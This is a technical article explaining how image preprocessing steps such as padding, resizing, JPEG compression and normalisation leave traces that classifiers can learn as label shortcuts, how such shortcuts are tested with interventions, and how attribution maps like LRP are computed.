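# Preprocessing artifacts in neural network inputs: how they change model behaviour and how they are detected during development

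## How preprocessing can reveal the label to a model

A neural network that classifies images receives each one as an array of numbers with a fixed shape. The input pipeline, a sequence of operations, produces this array from the stored file. Any of these operations can leave a preprocessing artifact, which is a pattern that the pipeline created or altered and that is unrelated to what the data should show. If an artifact occurs more often with one label than another, the network can learn to detect the artifact instead of learning the task. Researchers have documented the problem mostly in images, but the same mechanism can affect other kinds of data.

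These networks learn from images that each carry a label, the answer the developers want, such as "horse" or "malignant". Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. This procedure doesn't specify which property of an image should produce the answer.

### One photograph through the pipeline

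PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, comes with a sample photograph of 517 by 606 pixels and a ready-made classifier, ResNet-50. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists the preprocessing steps a photograph needs before the classifier can use it.

The pipeline first decodes the JPEG file, expanding the compressed picture into three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. It then resizes the picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, which makes the sample photograph 256 by 300. It does this because photographs vary in size, while the network learned to recognise objects at roughly one scale and processes images in batches of a single shape. Next, the pipeline crops the picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels, discarding about a third of the resized picture on the assumption that the subject is somewhere in the middle.

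The assumption may be bad for a medical scan, and many pipelines pad instead of cropping. They scale the longer side to the required length and fill the remaining space. Such a pipeline would fit the sample photograph into a 256-pixel square by shrinking it to a width of 218 pixels and adding 38 columns of black or copied edge pixels.

The last step is normalisation. The pipeline divides each value v by 255, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

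z = (v/255 − μ) / σ

For the red channel, μ is 0.485 and σ is 0.229, so a black pixel becomes −2.12 and a white one 2.25. Training tends to go better when the inputs centre on zero and have a similar spread, and the trained weights are suited only to inputs on that scale.

The numbers used in preprocessing are conventions. A newer set of weights for ResNet-50 requires images to be resized to 232 pixels rather than 256, and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that there is no standard recipe. The numbers don't depend on what the photograph shows, but each step changes the array in its own way, by adding a border, blurring the image or shifting its brightness.

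### Shortcuts, and two kinds of horse

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers did not mean the model to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue, which they identify by its good scores on standard benchmarks and its failure under more demanding conditions.

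Making correct predictions for an unintended reason is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed, in the early 1900s, to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse began tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head.

The best-known machine counterpart comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image as one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. The two performed almost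 equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision here measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

About a fifth of the horse photographs, however, carried a copyright watermark near the bottom edge, and on those the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the watermark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers edited the watermark out of a picture, and it labelled a sports car in a meadow "horse" when they pasted the watermark in. Neither the benchmark's organisers nor its contestants noticed this for years. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the benchmark's makers collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark.

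The watermark on the horse pictures is a shortcut but not a preprocessing artifact, because it was already in the stored files, where someone could have found it by looking through them. The other classifier in the same study, a neural network, recognised some aeroplanes by the borders that its pipeline had added to make the pictures square. Those borders do not appear in the stored files. They can be fixed by changing the pipeline's code, whereas fixing the watermark requires editing or replacing the photographs.

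A preprocessing artifact is harder to separate from a difference in the original data when the pipeline transforms that difference. If one class has larger images, resizing shrinks them more, which turns a difference in size into a difference in texture. This still counts as a preprocessing artifact because the pipeline altered the pattern that reaches the network.

### Three conditions for harm

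A preprocessing artifact damages a model only if three things are true together:

1. The step leaves a trace in the array that the network receives.
2. The trace correlates with the label in the training data.
3. The model uses the trace.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and a good deal of published work stops partway down the list.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers shrank photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them back to their original size and subtracted the originals, leaving only the distortion from resizing. Three networks trained only on this distortion identified the collection a photograph came from 88 to 89% of the time. On the ordinary photographs, their accuracy was 84 to 87%. Resizing evidently leaves a trace that networks can learn. However, models are not deployed to identify collections, and the experiment does not show whether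 the trace would correlate with a label such as "cat".

Whether a preprocessing artifact correlates with the label depends on the dataset. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) audited public mammography collections and found one in which image dimensions differed between the classes. Resizing every image to a standard input size removed that difference, but a difference in texture remained and separated the classes with an AUC of about 0.85. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) Any network trained on this collection could therefore use texture as a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that a particular network has learned to do so.

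*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of JPEG compression traces that people can hardly see, reviews earlier findings that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues even when more informative ones are present, if the informative ones are harder to learn. But in the horse study, removing the watermark left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. This result is not fully comparable with the Fisher vector classifier's, because the classifier learned from the 2007 edition of the benchmark and the network from the 2012 edition, where watermarks may have been rarer. Still, it shows that a cue in a benchmark's pictures need not matter to every model that scores well on them.

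### Why the test set misses it

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this difficulty. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape and location each separate the two classes, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Testing the network on new pictures made the same way cannot show which rule it learned, since all three rules give the right answer. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the class.

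A preprocessing artifact that reveals the label in the training images is almost certain to reveal it in the test images too, because developers deliberately send both through the same pipeline. Suppose a padded border appears on 90% of the images in class A and 10% of those in class B, and a model responds to the border alone. The model scores 90% on a test set with equal numbers of each class, but only 50% on images where the border appears on half of each class.

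*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) gives a measured example of label leakage in audio. Researchers mixed coughs into a dataset of emotional speech, but only into the utterances labelled "happy". On held-out recordings, the AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The model trained with coughs is much better by this measure, but it has very likely learned to detect coughs.

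Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that validation data, which developers hold back for choosing between candidate models, often contain the correlation too. A developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate may therefore pick the one that depends most on the shortcut.

Testing a model on data from another source can reveal that it relies on a cue correlated with the label, provided that the correlation doesn't hold in the new data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

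### Mismatch and leakage are different faults

People often confuse label-revealing traces with two other preprocessing problems.

In a pipeline mismatch, a model's inputs in deployment are preprocessed differently from its training inputs. *Common pitfalls*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives a simple example. A linear model trained on rescaled inputs has a mean squared error of 62.8 on inputs that have not been rescaled, compared with 0.9 on inputs that have.

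Preprocessing can also cause errors by distorting the input without leaking any information about the label, as can happen when a model moves to a new device. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model that measures fetal heads on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. When the images were squeezed straight into the required shape, the measurements were off by 49 mm on average. When the same images were padded to keep their proportions, the same model was off by 17 mm. Squeezing a head along one axis makes it look smaller, and the model under-measured every head. Preprocessing was only part of the problem, since even the best pipeline left the error almost seven times as large as in the hospital setting.

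Test-set leakage means that test data influence the preprocessing. A mild form is computing the normalisation mean over all images, including the test images. scikit-learn gives a more drastic example with 200 cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random binary label, so there is nothing to learn and accuracy should be about 50%. Selecting the 25 features that best match the labels across all 200 cases before splitting off a test set gives a test accuracy of 76%, compared with 50% when the features are selected using only the training cases.

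A mismatch between training and test preprocessing lowers the measured score, so developers tend to notice it. Leakage and label-revealing traces both raise the score, but they need different fixes. scikit-learn recommends combining preprocessing and the model in one object, which learns its statistics from the training data only and applies the same operations to all data. This addresses both mismatch and leakage, but it does not remove a trace that reveals the label. If preprocessing adds a label-revealing border to the training images, a consistent pipeline adds the same border to the test images.

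### Intervention tests

To find out whether a model uses a trace, developers have to run an intervention test, which changes only that trace and measures how the model's output responds. If f(x) is the model's score for a class on input x, and x′ is the same input with the trace removed or inserted, the test measures f(x′) − f(x), ideally over many inputs. Correlations in the data are not enough. Among the stars and moons, location and shape predict the label equally well, so only moving a star can show which one the model uses. An attribution map, which scores each pixel by its contribution to a prediction, can suggest which cue to test. If the map highlights the border of an image, developers still need to edit the border to check whether the model relies on it.

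Removing the watermark from the horse picture stopped the classifier from labelling it "horse", and adding the watermark to the car picture was enough to make the classifier label that "horse" too.

Pfungst had done much the same with the real horse. He put large blinders on Hans, who answered 2 of 35 questions (6%) correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Pfungst also gave the cue at a wrong answer. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

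Researchers can also remove the part of the input that should determine the label and check whether the model performs just as well. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, cites Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before. Those models must have used information from outside the lungs, although the test does not show what it was.

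*Seeing Why* (2026) reports that an experimental quantum classifier drew its evidence for "leopard" from the edge of the picture, where the leopard photographs had a dark top row. When the researchers replaced a border two pixels wide with each picture's average, accuracy on leopards dropped to 10% and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. This is strong evidence that the border mattered. But the border made up 23% of the picture, so the edit also removed real content and added a flat frame that was absent from the training images, which may explain some of the drop. After the researchers trimmed 4% from every side and retrained the model with random crops, the border's typical share of the leopard evidence fell from 0.89 to 0.17. However, they had chosen the trim after looking at test pictures and then kept the same test split, a case of test-set leakage that they disclose.

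When a developer changes a pipeline's padding from black to grey, the predictions can shift simply because the new padding doesn't match the padding used in training. There is much stronger evidence that the model uses black borders to predict the label if grey padding mainly lowers accuracy on the classes whose training pictures had black borders, and if pasting black borders onto other pictures raises the scores for those same classes.

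## What padding, resizing and normalisation leave in the input

Padding, resizing and normalisation are simple arithmetic, so a developer can work out on paper what traces each one leaves in the input array. The calculation shows what a trace encodes, such as a photograph's original shape or size, but not whether the trace correlates with a label or whether a model uses it. For some traces, particularly those left by normalisation, there is little published evidence beyond the arithmetic.

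### Bars around the picture

A pipeline that scales an image's longest side to 256 pixels and pads the result to a square shrinks a 500 by 375 photograph to 256 by 192, then adds 32 rows above it and 32 below. A central crop may not remove all of this padding. Cropping the square to 227 by 227 pixels, an input size that some older networks use, removes only 29 of the 64 padded rows, and the other 35 fill 15% of the cropped image's height.

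For a picture whose short side is r times its long side, the bars fill this fraction of the cropped picture, as long as the result is positive:

1 − 256r/227

That comes to 25% for a 3:2 photograph and 37% for a 16:9 video frame. The bars vanish only when r is above 0.89, when the picture is nearly square. A portrait photograph has bars at the left and right instead. The bars therefore show orientation and aspect ratio, but not size. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels gets the same bars as the one of 500 by 375. This helps a network predict the label only if shape correlates with the label, as it does in some published datasets.

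The fill affects how easy the bars are to detect. Suppose a column of pixels begins 7, 5, 3, 6 at the top edge of the picture. Zero padding puts 0, 0, 0 above it, replication padding puts 7, 7, 7, and reflection padding puts 6, 3, 5, the values below the 7 in reverse order. *Padding Module* (2023) lists these as the traditional techniques.

Padding with a constant value adds a flat bar that usually meets the picture at a sharp edge. Copying the border softens that edge but produces streaks, and subtracting each padded row from the next still gives exactly zero in every column. Mirrored rows have natural texture, so they are much harder to tell from the photograph. They still leave a seam, because the pixels directly above and below the picture's original edge are equal in every column, which almost never happens across a whole row of a real photograph.

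"Zero padding" is also ambiguous, because the colour of the padding depends on whether the pipeline pads before or after normalising. If it pads before, zero means black, which PyTorch's normalisation constants turn into −2.12 in the red channel. If it pads afterwards, zero means the average colour of the training images, a mid-grey with a red value of about 124 out of 255.

### Zeros inside the network

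Convolutional networks pad again inside their layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. At the edges the filter extends past the input, so the layer surrounds the input with extra values, usually zeros. Because the filter is the same at every position, people long assumed that such a network could identify what was in a picture but not where it was.

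A row of identical pixels shows how the zeros change that. If every pixel is 1 and the filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours, the result away from the edge is 3. The first pixel has a zero on one side, so its result is 2. After a second layer with the same filter, the row begins 5, 8, 9, 9, and after a third it begins 13, 22, 26, 27, 27. A pixel's distance from the edge can now be read from its value, up to three pixels in, and each further layer extends this range. If the layers had copied the border value instead, every value after the third layer would be 27.

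*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) makes the same point in terms of probability. In a noisy image, a pixel inside the picture has essentially no chance of being exactly zero. A patch that contains zeros must therefore come from the border, and the arrangement of the zeros narrows down where on the border it lies.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether real classifiers carry position information. They froze two object-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and attached one small unpadded layer to each. They trained that layer to output the same image for every photograph, a ramp from dark on one side to bright on the other. Because the ramp is unrelated to the photograph, the layer can succeed only if the frozen network's features encode each pixel's position.

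The output's rank correlation with the ramp, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. When the small layer received the raw photograph instead of the features, the correlation was 0.012. On blank white images it was 0.873 for VGG16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152, so the correlation did not come from the objects in the photographs.

Removing the padding from VGG16 cut its correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. This points to padding as the cause, but the network was trained with padding, so removing it also disrupts the features in other ways. Islam, Kowal and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), by training a separate five-layer network with each kind of padding. They then tried to recover the ramp and a second pattern, a blob centred in the image.

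| Padding inside the layers | Correlation with ramp | Correlation with centred blob |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Values from the opposite edge | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Copied border | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Mirror | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Padding with zeros reveals the most about position. Copied and mirrored borders reveal little more than no padding, as expected from the row of ones. The blob can be partly recovered even without padding, perhaps because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

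### Do networks use position?

A network's features can reveal position even if the network doesn't rely on it. In the 2020 study, Islam and colleagues also trained VGG16 to outline objects, with and without padding. The score for overlap with the correct outlines was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without it. They took this as evidence that the task depends on position.

The 2021 experiments suggest that lost resolution explains part of the drop. Without padding, each layer's output shrinks, so the network draws outlines on a coarser grid. This caused most of the loss in a similar outlining test, where Islam and colleagues measured 64.1% with zero padding, 9.2% without padding, and 61.9% when they stretched the unpadded layers' outputs back to full size.

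Another of their tests is closer to what happens when a pipeline adds bars to a picture. They pasted small pictures, 32 pixels square, at random places on a canvas 13 times as wide and high, and trained networks to name the object. With zero padding in the layers, accuracy was about 80% whatever the canvas colour. Without it, accuracy was 78.8% on a black canvas, 48.7% on one in the dataset's average colour and 24.9% on a white one. The team had normalised only the pasted picture, so the black canvas consisted of exact zeros and acted as the missing padding. Few pipelines surround a picture with that much blank space, but developers often choose the fill colour without much thought, and here it changed accuracy by up to 54 percentage points in networks without zero padding.

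Whether the position signal helps depends on the task. On photographs of street scenes, a network with zero padding outlined objects in the outermost 5% of the image slightly better than one with mirror padding (72.6% against 71.9%). On photographs of ground surfaces, where position should be irrelevant, a ResNet-50 was right 85.0% of the time with mirror padding and 81.7% with zero padding.

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) report the most direct test of whether networks use padding. They searched three released classifiers for filters that respond differently to the padded border than to any ordinary edge in the picture. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, around 2% of the filters they examined. They switched the 81 filters in ResNet-50 to mirror padding without retraining or changing anything else.

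Over the whole validation set, the network's probability for "drum" fell by 9%, and its probability for "cheetah" rose by 10%. The probabilities of 37 of the 1,000 classes changed by more than 7%. The classes that lost probability were nearly all objects, and those that gained were nearly all animals. Switching 81 randomly chosen filters had much less effect, but this is a weak control because the team drew them from filters that hadn't reacted to the padding.

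Even among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, the two versions of the network chose different classes for only 67. So this classifier does use the border, but only to slightly favour some classes over others. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn that a row of zeros anywhere in the input should trigger the same filters, so the network would respond to a stray black line as if it were the edge of the picture. They suggest adding random rows of zeros during training to prevent this, but did not test it.

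Most classifiers average each feature over the whole picture before the final decision, but information about position can survive this step. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to report where on a black canvas a picture lay. The networks were right 100% of the time after averaging, whether the padding was zero, mirrored or copied. Some features respond only to certain places, so the list of averages still holds the location. When the team shuffled the order of the features, accuracy on a grid of 49 places fell to about 21–24%. The experiment shows that the architecture can carry location, but an ordinary classifier may carry less because it isn't trained to report it.

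The same study tested a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. The model gave the same answer 70.1% of the time after a picture was shifted by up to eight pixels. Training it to produce similar features for two crops of one picture raised that figure to 85.6% and left accuracy at 72.6%, so the model had not needed much of its sensitivity to position to classify the pictures.

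Later work on image generators also points to the constant padding value as the cause. *StyleID++* (2026) reports that in the generator SDXL, mirrored or copied padding cut a measure of position leakage about fivefold compared with zero padding, and padding with values from the opposite edge reduced it to zero. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and receive the position of each patch explicitly, so changing the padding in convolutional layers does not remedy their position bias. *What DINO saw* (2026) traces position-dependent patterns in these models' features to their position encoding, and reduces the bias with a different encoding.

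Padding with copied border values can also cause errors. In *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025), a network predicted how hot rock flows inside a planet. Both zeros and copied values caused errors at the edges, which grew into false bubbles of hot material that rose and destabilised the simulation. A network can sometimes learn to compensate for padding. The image-enlarging network in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) had roughly the same level of error near the border with every padding method. Its overall error was slightly higher with zeros, possibly because it used some of its capacity to correct for them.

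A convolutional network can treat a flat band at the edge of a picture differently from the same band in the middle, so it can distinguish a padded bar from a strip of clear sky.

### Resizing and lost detail

The finest pattern a digital image can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Each cycle takes two pixels, so a row of 128 pixels holds at most 64 cycles. If a pipeline enlarges the row to 224 pixels, it has room for 112 cycles, but the new pixels are blends of old neighbours and add no detail. The enlarged image therefore has no real detail above about 57% (64/112) of the new grid's highest frequency.

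A photograph shrunk from 1,000 pixels to 224 can contain detail as fine as 224 pixels can hold, while one enlarged to 224 from a smaller original is systematically smoother. When the original images in one class are smaller than those in another, resizing turns that difference in size into a difference in texture.

Interpolation, the rule for computing the new pixels, also leaves a pattern. Along a row, linear interpolation sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the two nearest old ones. A new pixel that falls almost on top of an old one keeps nearly all of that pixel's noise, while averaging halves the noise variance for one that falls halfway between two. In an enlargement from 128 to 224 pixels, the noise variance swings between 50% and 87% of its original value in a sequence that repeats every seven pixels. Other enlargement factors give different patterns. The eye won't notice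 this variation, but convolutional filters are good at detecting regular patterns.

Shrinking has the opposite problem, because the picture may contain more detail than the new grid can hold. Suppose a picture 448 pixels wide contains a fabric with 150 fine stripes, and the pipeline halves its width by keeping every second pixel. The new grid is 224 pixels wide and can hold at most 112 stripes, so the original 150 turn into a false pattern of 224 − 150 = 74 broader stripes, an effect called aliasing. Blurring the picture before dropping pixels prevents this but loses some sharpness.

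Image libraries differ in whether they blur a picture when shrinking it. The Python library Pillow averages over a wider area, whereas OpenCV's default method reads only the nearest pixels. Two pipelines with the same setting, "bilinear, 224 by 224", can therefore produce noticeably different textures from the same file. These differences remain in a dataset that combines images from both pipelines.

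### What JPEG adds

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 20, a strength of 47 becomes 40, and a strength of 9 becomes 0. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are usually largest for the finest patterns. After decoding, the image lacks some fine detail and has small jumps in pixel value where the blocks meet, at every eighth pixel.

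Resizing stretches or shrinks this grid along with the picture. If the original was W pixels wide and the input is 224, the jumps end up 8 × 224/W pixels apart, which is 14 pixels for an original width of 128 and 4 for a width of 448. The spacing therefore encodes the original width, even though resizing was meant to remove differences in width. Photographs wider than 896 pixels mostly lose the pattern, because the jumps would be less than two pixels apart, too close together for the resized image to represent.

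Decoding a file to an array does not undo any of this. If one class came from JPEG files and the other from a lossless format, the difference reaches the network even though the file names and extensions do not. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) shows that the amount of compression and resizing can be predicted from the features of released models that were never trained to predict it.

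### When training and deployment resize differently

Much research concerns pipeline mismatches in resizing. These mismatches are usually unrelated to the label, but they show whether networks are sensitive to resizing at all.

Standard preprocessing tends to make objects appear larger in training than in testing. PyTorch's usual training step cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, while the test pipeline shrinks the whole photograph and takes the centre. If the photograph is square and the random cut covers half its area, an object appears about 1.24 times as large in training as in testing. Touvron and colleagues drew attention to this kind of discrepancy in 2019. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) recounts that they recovered much of the lost accuracy by briefly retraining the network at the test resolution.

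A network can be most accurate at a resolution it was not trained on. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) trained versions of ResNet-50 on crops of 64 to 176 pixels and found that accuracy was highest above the training resolution. Enlarging the test image also enlarges the objects in it, which brings them back to the size they had during training.

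However, retraining at the test resolution doesn't always help. In the bird study, which compared fourteen resolutions and six architectures, the effect had opposite signs for convolutional networks and for large transformers trained without labels. The two pipelines compared differed in more than the retraining, so the results don't show which difference was responsible.

*The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger losses in models that answer questions about medical images. Models trained on images at their native resolution lost between 7.0% and 48.7% of their performance, depending on the task, when given smaller versions. Some loss is inevitable because a smaller image contains less information. But training with half of the images at a lower resolution removed most of the loss, and reduced performance at high resolution by only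 1.0% on average. Much of the original loss must therefore have occurred because the models had not been trained on small images.

Smaller discrepancies matter too:

- **Decoding:** different libraries can turn the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, because some use a faster approximation. *SysNoise* (2023) measured a drop in accuracy when the decoder in deployment differed from the one in training, and lists resizing and colour conversion as further sources of inconsistency.
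- **Cropping:** leaving out the central crop changed the accuracy of the models in *MLModelScope* (2020) by between 1.45% and 7.5%.
- **Proportions:** in the ultrasound study that squeezed images of fetal heads into shape, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, the squeezing also made the models erratic. Results varied between five trained models with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm, compared with 0.57 mm when padding preserved the proportions.

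If a model's accuracy changes with the resizing code, the model must be responding to something the code did. It would plausibly also pick up a resizing trace that happened to predict the label, but the change in accuracy doesn't show that any of these models did so.

### Normalising each image by its own values

Some pipelines, such as PyTorch's, normalise every image with the same fixed constants. Many medical pipelines instead use each image's own mean and standard deviation, because a scan's brightness often depends on the scanner and its settings. *Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* (2020), a survey of methods for outlining lesions in brain scans, describes this as common, along with rescaling each scan to the range from 0 to 1. With either of these per-image methods, a change in one part of an image can alter the values in every other part.

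Imagine an image with no noise and only two brightness levels. A bright region of value b covers a fraction f of the pixels, and the background has value a. The mean is

μ = a + f(b − a)

and the standard deviation is

σ = (b − a)√(f(1 − f))

After standardisation, a background pixel has the value

(a − μ)/σ = −√(f/(1 − f))

Both brightness levels cancel out, so the background value depends only on the size of the region. If the region covers 1% of the image, every background pixel becomes about −0.10; if it covers 4%, about −0.20. A network given only one corner of the image could therefore infer the size of a lesion at the other end.

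Noise in real images weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. Suppose every pixel has random noise with standard deviation s, and the region is brighter than the background by 3s. After normalisation, the background averages −0.03 when the region covers 1% of the image and −0.10 when it covers 4%. This difference of 0.07 is too small to detect in a single pixel, where the noise is about 0.9, but the average over the 50,000 pixels of a typical input has a random error of only about 0.004 if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In practice, differences in anatomy and scanner settings would weaken the relationship further, and how much of it remains has to be measured.

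This affects tests that cover part of an image to see whether a model needs it. If a researcher standardises a scan and then covers the tumour, the uncovered pixels still reflect the tumour's size. Covering the tumour before standardising avoids this but also changes every other pixel, so the model's output may shift for a reason unrelated to the missing tumour.

Min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in an image and divides by the range, is even more fragile. In a scan where tissue values run from 0 to 1,000, the brightest tissue becomes 1.0. If the scan also contains a metal marker with a value of 4,000, the same tissue becomes 0.25, and all of the anatomy falls in the bottom quarter of the range. A crop made after scaling therefore reveals that the marker was there, even if it excludes the marker itself. If technicians place markers more often on patients with suspicious findings,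 a model can use overall darkness as a shortcut for predicting those findings.

Some pipelines in the multiple sclerosis survey guard against such outliers by clipping values to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles before rescaling. This removes the influence of a marker that covers less than 1% of the image, but a marker that covers 2% still affects the rescaling.

Documented cases of a network exploiting either effect seem scarce, but the conditions for it are common in the literature. For instance, *Semi-Supervised Brain Lesion Segmentation with an Adapted Mean Teacher Model* (2019) standardised each stroke patient's scan by the mean and standard deviation of the whole brain and then gave the network small patches. Each patch could therefore carry a hint of how much damage lay elsewhere in the brain. The experiments had a different purpose and didn't test whether the network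 used this hint.

Parkinson's researchers have long had a partial remedy. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Neuroimaging in Parkinson's Disease* (2023) reports that they often compute the reference brightness from the brain without the striatum, the region where the disease shows up in these scans. A change in the striatum then can't alter the rest of the image. According to the paper, the mean of the whole image is an acceptable approximation because the striatum often has little effect on it.

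Another method in the same paper divides by the average of the brightest 3% of the image, and this choice could matter more. If those brightest pixels are in the striatum and disease halves its signal, the division doubles the apparent brightness of everything else.

Normalising with fixed constants avoids all of this, because a background pixel of a given value always maps to the same number. But it also preserves every difference between scanners, which can allow a model to identify the hospital an image came from. No setting removes both problems, and which is worse depends on the data.

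### Constants computed on the test data too

Computing fixed normalisation constants over both the training and test images is a mild form of test-set leakage. With large image collections, its effect on the input is tiny. If 10,000 training images have an average red value of 0.485 and 1,000 test images have an average of 0.495, pooling them moves the mean by 0.0009, which shifts every normalised red value by 0.004. The shift is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any image's label.

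Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on tabular data rather than images. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared correct and leaky procedures on 2,047 datasets. Computing the normalisation on all the data changed the AUC by 0.000 on average. The gain was 0.005 with only 50 rows of data and had disappeared by 500 rows. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similarly small change of −0.01 percentage points on eight datasets. Steps that used the test labels had a larger effect. Replacing each category with the average label of its members, including test cases, raised the AUC by 2.42 points, although the categories were random and unrelated to the label.

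Neither study used neural networks or images, and Roth leaves open whether the result carries over to them. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing*, show that fitting a transformation on the training and test cases together, even without labels, can substantially bias the test score upwards or downwards, because the test cases no longer behave like new ones. The size and direction of the bias depend on the data, the transformation, the model and the number of cases.

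*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) constructs an example with 240 rows whose distribution shifts strongly. Normalising all the rows together gave an accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 82.5% when the normalisation in each round of testing used only that round's training data. The example is illustrative, and its size and shift were chosen to make the effect visible.

Large effects in such demonstrations can have more than one cause. Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu (2026), in *fastml*, simulated ten hospitals whose measurements differed by a constant offset, and tested a model on each hospital in turn. Their leaky procedure standardised each hospital's data separately, including the test hospital's, and scored much higher than the correct procedure, which applied a single normalisation learned from the other nine hospitals and so left the offsets in place. The gap therefore reflects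 both leakage and the benefit of removing the offsets. A hospital could obtain that benefit legitimately, without any labels, by standardising each new patient's scan using statistics from scans it had already collected.

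## How attribution maps are computed and compared across a dataset

Developers often start with attribution maps to find out which preprocessing artifacts a trained network may be using. Each map shows how much each pixel in one image contributes to one output of one model, such as the score for "aeroplane". Researchers define this contribution in several ways, and the definitions can give different results even for a single neuron.

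### Gradients, occlusion and relevance

A gradient map records how fast the score changes with small changes to each pixel. An occlusion map records how much covering each pixel or patch lowers the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the pixels by working backwards through the network.

A neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 2 and −1 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, 2 + 2 − 1, so its output is 3. The gradient is the list of weights, 1, 2 and −1, whatever the inputs are. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when one input is set to zero. The drop is 2 for the first input and 2 for the second. Removing the third input raises the output to 4, so its score is −1. The second input is twice as important as the first by the gradient and equally important by occlusion.

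Lapuschkin and colleagues found that gradients and LRP gave different maps for a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The gradient was largest around the ball, in places where the ball's presence would have changed the output most, while LRP highlighted the ball itself. As training went on, LRP also highlighted the tunnel the network had learned to dig through the wall, but the gradient map never did. The researchers count this in LRP's favour, though that judgement depends on what a person would expect to matter in the game.

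Occlusion is the closest method to an intervention test and shares its main weakness, which is that the result depends on what fills the covered patch. It is also slow. Covering a 224 by 224 picture one 16-pixel square at a time takes 196 runs of the network, whereas LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Occlusion can also miss a cue that appears twice, as padding usually does. Suppose a network responds to a flat bar at the top or bottom of a picture and needs only one of them. Covering either bar alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score zero.

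### Passing the score back through the layers

LRP gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score, then moves that relevance back one layer at a time. In the version that counts only positive contributions, neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_k q_kj) R_j

from the neurons j that it feeds. Here q_ij is the value of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, or zero if that product is negative.

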